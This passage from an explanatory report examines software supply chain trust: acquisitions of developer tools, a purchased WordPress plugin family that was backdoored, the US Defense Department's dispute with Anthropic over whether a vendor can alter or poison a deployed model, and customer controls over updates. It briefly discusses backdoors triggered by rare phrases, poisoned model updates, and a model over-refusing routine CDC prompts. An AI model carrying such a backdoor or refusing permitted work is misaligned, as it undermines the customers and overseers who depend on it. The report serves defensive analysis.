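A later purchase is closer to the Bun case. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Pierre Computer Company, whose open-source libraries the Codex app already uses to display files and changes. It again cited product development, specifically better tools for building and reviewing code.

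### Python developers and the right to copy

The Astral announcement worried many Python developers. Willison feared that OpenAI might use its control of uv as leverage against Anthropic. Participants in *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum, were also concerned about python-build-standalone, a set of ready-made copies of Python that Astral maintains and uv relies on. Many other packaging tools use it. One participant thought it would be a real problem for a single company to own it, especially one with OpenAI's public image. Work to produce similar copies on the official Python site had begun in October 2025, before the deal.

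The main reply was that anyone may fork Astral's code, meaning copy it and continue it under another name. Willison quotes Douglas Creager of Astral, who acknowledged that nobody can guarantee what a company will want years from now, but argued that under the licence the worst case is "fork and move on", not "software disappears forever".

*Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, a second forum discussion with the same title as Willison's article, considered how many people could maintain a fork of uv. GitHub listed 536 contributors to uv, but only 57 accounts had made at least five changes. Two of those were bots, one was Claude and nine belonged to Astral's staff, which left at most 45 people. Another participant doubted that there were more than five likely maintainers. Optimists pointed to OpenTofu and pygame-ce, two forks that have kept going.

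OpenAI is getting Astral's team as well as its tools, which weakens one sceptic's argument that OpenAI would have forked the tools instead of paying for them if forking were realistic. The purchase does show that the team is valuable, and a volunteer fork would have to manage without it. One developer in *OpenAI to acquire Astral* gave this as the reason for not forking yet, saying that Astral puts in far more paid work than any fork could. The licence will still allow a fork later.

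AI has probably reduced the work of forking, as the Bun rewrite suggests. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists conditions for such a rewrite that a new team of volunteers might not meet, most importantly a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests.

The right to fork mainly protects users against neglect, higher prices or a change of direction. It doesn't protect them against a malicious update, because they can only switch to a fork after someone notices the problem. Every machine that updates automatically will also keep installing the buyer's updates until somebody changes its settings.

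### Buying a project in order to attack its users

WordPress is software for running websites, and its users extend it with plugins that update through a central directory, WordPress.org. A small team from India built more than 30 free plugins under the name Essential Plugin. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* reports that the team listed the business for sale on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses, after its revenue fell by 35 to 45 per cent. A buyer known only as "Kris", with a background in search marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling, paid a six-figure sum for it in early 2025.

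| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | The buyer creates a new publishing account |
| 14–16 May 2025 | The old team makes its last changes, and the plugins' author details change |
| 8 August 2025 | The new account's first change adds the backdoor |
| 5–6 April 2026 | The buyer activates the backdoor |
| 7 April 2026 | WordPress.org closes 31 plugins |
| 8 April 2026 | WordPress.org forces an update that disables the backdoor |

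The update of 8 August was described as a compatibility check but added 191 lines of code. The plugins already had a component for collecting usage statistics, and the new lines let the buyer's server tell that component which functions to run on the website. The server sent no harmful instructions for 240 days, then had the plugins insert spam into the websites' main settings file. The spam appeared only to Google's search crawler, so the owners noticed nothing. The forced update disabled the connection to the server but left the altered settings file in place.

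GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-6443* (2026), rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and attributes it to the sale of the plugins to "a malicious threat actor".

A signature check or a provenance record would not have helped, because the buyer was entitled to publish and did so through the normal channel. A 24-hour waiting period would have expired 239 days too early. A buyer can wait, but someone who steals a publisher's access has to act before the real owner notices, and such thefts tend to be discovered much sooner. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* describes an attack in the same week on Smart Slider 3 Pro, a plugin with 800,000 installations. The attackers broke into the company's update system, and the malicious version was detected after about six hours.

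Buying software to reach its users can also be cheap. In 2017 someone bought the Display Widgets plugin, which had 200,000 installations, for $15,000, or 7.5 cents per website, and used it to spread loan advertisements. According to anchor.host, the same buyer went on to compromise at least nine plugins this way.

WordPress.org reviews new plugins, but when a plugin changes hands, the site neither reviews it again nor tells its users. Any system where publishing rights pass with an account has the same weakness, including those that supply libraries and extensions to AI agents. Several AI tools have changed hands recently. Willison mentions that within about three months OpenAI had also bought Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, and Crixet, an editor for scientific documents, and had hired the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, which was moving to a foundation. These tools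 went to a well-known company or a foundation, so their users could at least find out who was in charge. A small plugin for a coding agent could be sold with much less publicity.

### Comparing the choices

A vendor that is uneasy about a dependency has several options besides buying it. The table compares them.

| Choice | Who can change what the product includes | Speed of fixes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
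| Buy the project | The vendor's staff, and the authors of any outside code in the project | Fast, and the vendor's own users can have them first | The price and the team's salaries |
| Keep a private copy | The vendor's staff | Slow, unless somebody follows the original and transfers each fix | Engineers who know the code, for as long as the product uses it |
| Fund the maintainers | The same outsiders as before | Probably faster than unpaid work, with no guarantee | Whatever the vendor chooses to give |
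| Sign a contract with the owner | The same outsiders, under agreed rules | Within the agreed deadline, if the owner keeps to it | A regular fee and legal work |
| Fix the version | Nobody, until the vendor updates | None until the vendor updates | Almost nothing at first, but known flaws accumulate |

Locking the software to one version works well alongside all the other choices, including a purchase, because the vendor still needs to control when a new version enters its product. It can't be the only measure for long, because it also keeps out security patches.

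After the Essential Plugin attack, anchor.host made private copies of ten plugins for its customers' websites and used Claude Code to remove the component containing the backdoor. This is easy for a small plugin, but the private copies no longer receive fixes from anyone else, so the website manager is now responsible for them. Few vendors could do the same for a program the size of Bun, even with AI.

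Funding maintainers is most useful when the danger is exhaustion or a lack of income. Of the three projects that went up for sale, Bun had no revenue, Essential Plugin's revenue was shrinking, and Python developers had wondered for years how Astral would support itself. A vendor can see such signs well before a sale and offer help. It should also plan for its funding to end, because companies change their priorities. Microsoft, for example, funded a project to speed up Python and later stopped.

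Unlike a donation, a contract can oblige the owner to give, say, 90 days' notice of a sale, to offer the vendor the project first, and to bind any buyer to the same terms. But it requires an owner with a legal identity and a reason to sign, which many volunteers don't have. The only protection it offers against a buyer who intends to break the law is the notice, which gives the vendor time to stop using the software.

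Buying makes the most sense for a component like Bun, which runs inside the product with full permissions, would take a long time to replace and might otherwise go to a competitor. For a separate tool like uv, a vendor can get most of the security benefit by pinning the version and restricting what the tool may do. The choice also affects customers, because each component a vendor buys is one more layer that the vendor alone controls.

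### What to check when a dependency changes hands

The vendor can't count on anyone telling it about a sale, so it should record who publishes each dependency and have a program alert it to any change. For Essential Plugin, the new account and the altered author details were visible nearly three months before the backdoor. For Python packages, snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that a lock file can include provenance records, so a release without its usual record stands out. An honest sale can set off the same alert, for example when a project moves to the buyer's GitHub account. The alert should block the new version until a person has investigated.

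In the meantime, the vendor should stay on the last version that the previous owner published, identified by its hash. It should also save the source code and confirm, before there is an emergency, that its own staff can build the program from it. One developer who copied uv in the week of the Astral announcement admitted to not yet knowing how to build it.

Next, the vendor should find out who the buyer is and who can still publish new versions. A known company that keeps the original team, as Anthropic did with Bun, gives users someone to hold responsible and developers who know the code. With Essential Plugin, a single first name, a private email address and the sudden disappearance of the old developers were reason enough to stop installing updates. The vendor should also check what else the sale included. In the Astral deal, anyone who looked only at uv would have missed python-build-standalone.

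Users can then ask how the new owner makes releases. Scientific Python's *SPEC 8*, a set of recommendations for scientific software projects, advises maintainers to document their release process and to require a second maintainer's approval before publishing. If the new owner won't confirm that both practices continue, users have to trust one person they don't know.

Developers should read the whole first release under new ownership, compare it line by line with the old owner's last version, and check whether the differences match the release's description. In the WordPress case, 191 new lines would have been hard to explain as a compatibility check. Running the plugin on a test website would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because the buyer's server wasn't yet sending harmful instructions. Blocking connections to addresses that the dependency doesn't need would have helped, both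 then and eight months later. The extra scrutiny should last at least a year, since the Essential Plugin buyer waited for most of a year.

A vendor that buys a software project has to check whether somebody tampered with it before the sale. It should have the code examined before paying, rebuild the current release from source, and compare the result with the published file. On the day it takes over, it should replace every publishing token and signing key and remove access for anyone who isn't staying.

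## Limiting what the vendor itself can change

A vendor that keeps every third party out of its base software can still make changes that its customers may not want. Central control has allowed a quick repair to GPT-4o, but also an unapproved edit to Grok's prompt. Customers who let a vendor repair a system remotely also give that power to anyone who gains control of the vendor, such as someone who steals its credentials, a new owner or a government that can give it orders.

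Signatures, attestation and version counters don't restrict the vendor, because they are designed to verify the vendor's software and let it run. Most customers rely on their contract and on the vendor's wish to keep their business. In 2026 the US Department of Defense decided that this wasn't enough, and the public record of its dispute with Anthropic shows what one vendor can do to a model after delivering it.

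### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

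On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case while also negotiating the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable its model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two weeks later he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The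 Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the government lawyer Eric Hamilton, who feared that Anthropic would go beyond raising objections and manipulate the software.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't do this. Its lawyers wrote in the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, that there is "no back door or remote kill switch" (a kill switch would let the vendor stop the software remotely). Anthropic's staff can't log in to a Department system to change or disable a running model, and they can't see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic engineers with security clearance work under the Department's supervision if it gives them access to a deployed model.

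Anthropic said it can't push an update the Department hasn't approved. Nobody can patch a deployed Claude model like an ordinary program, so Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Department replaces the old one completely. Before each replacement, the Department and the cloud companies that host the model run security tests and compare the new model's answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

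The government then changed its argument. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was a poisoned new version of the model.

### Facts about the deployment and trust in the company

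A customer can largely check for itself whether Anthropic can switch off a running model. It can list every account with administrator rights, block all traffic to the vendor for a month on a test copy, and set that copy's clock forward a year. Software that needs a renewed licence or a signal from its vendor would stop. In the California lawsuit, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that Anthropic had a technical means of access, and had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that none existed.

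The Department tests each new model and can refuse it. But tests can't exclude a backdoor that responds to a rare phrase, so the Department still has to trust whoever trained the model. This applies to every AI vendor. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and Judge Lin observed that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The Department's only reason to fear a poisoned update from Anthropic in particular was that it no longer trusted the company, mainly because of what Anthropic had said in public during the negotiations.

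A customer with this fear has milder options than a ban. It can keep the version it has already tested and refuse the next one. Anthropic's lawyers also suggested acceptance criteria for new models, limits for particular missions, and a ban only on systems that might plausibly involve the two disputed uses.

Trained refusals let a vendor influence a model even without a kill switch. If Anthropic trains a model to decline a task, the model will decline it on a machine that Anthropic can't reach. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. This objection is strongest against refusals the customer doesn't know about. A vendor can answer much of it by giving the customer a list of what it trained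 the model to refuse, though the customer would have to trust that the list is complete.

A vendor that gives up remote control reassures the customer, but it also has to trust the customer and can no longer repair its own mistakes. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is only a contract term. The company can't enforce it technically or see whether the Department is breaking it. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model, it could warn the Department but couldn't withdraw the model.

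The dispute also shows how a government might take over a vendor's channel. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies' production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He didn't invoke it, and the threat concerned only what the government itself would receive. Customers in other countries could still reasonably ask what their vendor's government can order the vendor to do to their copies.

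### What the courts decided

The two designations led to two lawsuits with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law concerning the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that the law covers covert acts, not openly stated contract terms, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech.

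On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind it, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. The court also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do.

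The majority's reading could reach far beyond AI. National Law Review suggests that the government could now label an online service a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer because it can push updates. Vendors that sell to the American government therefore have a reason to limit their remote control and document any control they keep. Doing so may not be enough, since Anthropic had no such control over deployed models and still lost.

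On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

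The second designation stands until the court acts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors may not use Claude to perform Department contracts that contain the ban. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers, say, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether.

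### Three places to run a model

How much a vendor can change depends mostly on where the model runs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the refusals. The commercial version has filters that can intervene while a user is working, which Claude Gov's monitoring program can't do.

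The table compares three common arrangements. The times in the last column are rough estimates based on who has to act before a fix takes effect.

| Where the model runs | Who can change the model | Who can stop a change | How quickly a security fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's servers | The vendor, at any time and for all customers | The vendor. A customer can only choose an older version while the vendor still offers it, or leave | Within hours of the vendor finishing it |
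| In the customer's own cloud account | The customer, by installing a version from the vendor. The cloud company could also alter the machines | The customer, by keeping its present version | Days or weeks, depending on the customer's tests |
| On machines cut off from the internet | The customer's staff, who carry each new version in by hand | The customer | Weeks or months |

The second row assumes that the customer controls the machines. Many cloud companies offer models that a customer reaches through its own account but that run on the cloud company's systems. The cloud company then installs new versions, and the customer can only choose among those on offer. Encrypted memory and attestation reduce what the cloud company can do without the customer noticing.

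Cutting the machines off from the internet gives the customer the most control but also the most work. The vendor can't see that a filter is failing or tell which version is installed, so the customer has to watch for new releases itself. The people who carry files in also become part of the release path, and a careless one could bring in a poisoned file. The Defense Department's arrangement combines features of the second and third rows. Anthropic hands the model to the Department or to a contractor, which runs it on government systems.

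A small company without security staff is probably safest on the vendor's servers, because it would test updates badly and install them late. Control over updates is more useful to an organisation that could be seriously harmed by a sudden change in the model's behaviour and has people who can test for it.

### Authority to deliver and authority to permit

An article in Eurasia Review proposes separating a vendor's authority to deliver an update from its authority to change what the customer's system may do, so that customers need neither accept everything a vendor sends nor manage every update themselves. In its hypothetical example, an accountant's backup program updates itself overnight. The update is genuine and has a valid signature, but it includes a diagnostic change that the vendor's AI agent added and a faulty release process let through. As a result, by morning the program has stored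 a client's tax return in two places, although the accountant chose only one.

This story involves no attack. The vendor was entitled to repair the program but not to decide where the accountant's files go. Eurasia Review recommends that the customer set limits on sensitive records and outside connections, and enforce them outside the application where possible. Otherwise, an update that violates a limit could also remove it.

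An operating system or firewall that the customer controls holds the list of what the program may do. The vendor can ask the customer to allow more, but it can't lengthen the list through an update. The same approach works for a model that runs on the vendor's servers but acts through tools on the customer's machines. The customer can't stop the vendor from replacing the model, but it can prevent any model from reaching, for example, the payroll database.

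### One update from release to consent

Suppose an insurance company runs version 5.1 of a coding agent on 400 computers. The agent is allowed to read and edit project folders, run tests, and connect to two addresses, the vendor's model server and the company's code repository. The vendor releases version 5.2, which fixes a flaw that lets commands escape their restrictions. It also adds a feature that sends error reports to a third address.

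1. The vendor signs the program together with a list of every permission it needs. The list for 5.2 has one new entry, the third address.
2. The company's update server downloads the release. It checks the signature and the hash, and confirms that the version number is higher than 5.1. The 400 computers accept software only from this server.
3. The server compares the new permission list with the old one and finds the extra address. It leaves the firewall unchanged, so the address stays blocked.
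4. The company installs 5.2 on ten computers for a day. Staff confirm that the flaw is gone, that ordinary work still succeeds and that the error reports can't get out.
5. A second member of staff approves the release, and the company adds its own signature. The computers require both signatures, so a thief who has only the vendor's key can't install anything.
6. The other 390 computers install 5.2, a day after its release.
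7. The employee responsible for data protection decides separately about the third address. Error reports may contain pieces of the company's code, so this employee might refuse, or allow the reports only from computers that handle no customer data. Either decision changes the firewall and leaves the program alone.
8. The server records which computers have which version and which permissions, in case someone later finds a fault in 5.2.

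The procedure depends on version 5.2 still working when the customer refuses the new feature. Otherwise, a vendor could bundle an unwanted permission with an urgent fix, and the customer would have to accept both or neither. If the vendor leaves the address off its list, by mistake or on purpose, the firewall still blocks the connection and logs the attempt.

Comparing permission lists doesn't catch an update that misuses permissions it already has. Version 5.2, for example, could send the company's code to the vendor's model server, which is an allowed address. Such an update can also be a genuine, signed release, as the compromised SolarWinds updates of 2020 were. During the one-day test, staff should look at what the program sends as well as where it sends it.

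The list is least useful for a new model, which can behave very differently with the same permissions. The customer should test the old and new models on a fixed set of its own typical tasks, including some that the model should refuse, and compare their answers. A few dozen routine questions from disease specialists would probably have revealed the refusals that troubled the Centers for Disease Control. A vendor also can't ship a repair to a model's weights separately from its other changes, as it can with a program, because each new model entirely replaces the old one.

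### The risk of waiting

The main objection to customer approval is that customers who delay updates stay exposed while attackers study the published fix. Eurasia Review notes that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws.

Longer delays leave published flaws open for much more of the time. Suppose fixes come out once a week on average, at random times. A company that installs everything on one day every 30 days will have at least one published flaw open about 77 per cent of the time (1 − (7/30) × (1 − e^(−30/7))). If it installs each fix exactly one day after release, as in the example, that falls to about 13 per cent (1 − e^(−1/7)). With automatic installation it is close to zero.

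The objection is therefore very strong against monthly approval but much weaker against a one-day test. Eurasia Review accepts that ordinary users should leave automatic security updates on and that critical services need prompt maintenance. It would hold back only changes that expand a program's authority, as it would with a vendor's own releases.

This seems right for most customers, but a poisoned update that asks for no new permissions would install without the customer's approval, and the customer would depend on the vendor's own release controls. A hospital or a bank could reasonably hold even routine updates for a day and keep a faster route for fixes to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The delay would not help a small office where approval would mean clicking "yes" without looking.

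### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these duties compulsory for manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU, including software such as a commercial coding client. The Act also covers the servers behind a product if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the product can't perform one of its functions without them. It excludes products made exclusively for national security or defence, so it wouldn't govern a model like Claude Gov.

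The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to products that were already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification.

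Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and distribute security updates securely. The updates must be free, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later. To help manufacturers prepare, the EU's cybersecurity agency published technical advice on secure update mechanisms on 4 November 2026, according to Eurasia Review.

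The Act requires products, where appropriate, to install security updates automatically by default, but users must have an easy way to opt out and must be able to postpone an update. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from updates that add functions. The insurance company could then receive the fix in version 5.2 without the error reports.

The Act doesn't require a vendor to get separate consent before an update expands what a product may do. A customer that wants this has to put it in the contract, along with a permission list for every release and a promise that the vendor won't disable the software remotely without notice. The customer should also ask the vendor to name any government that could order it to break that promise.
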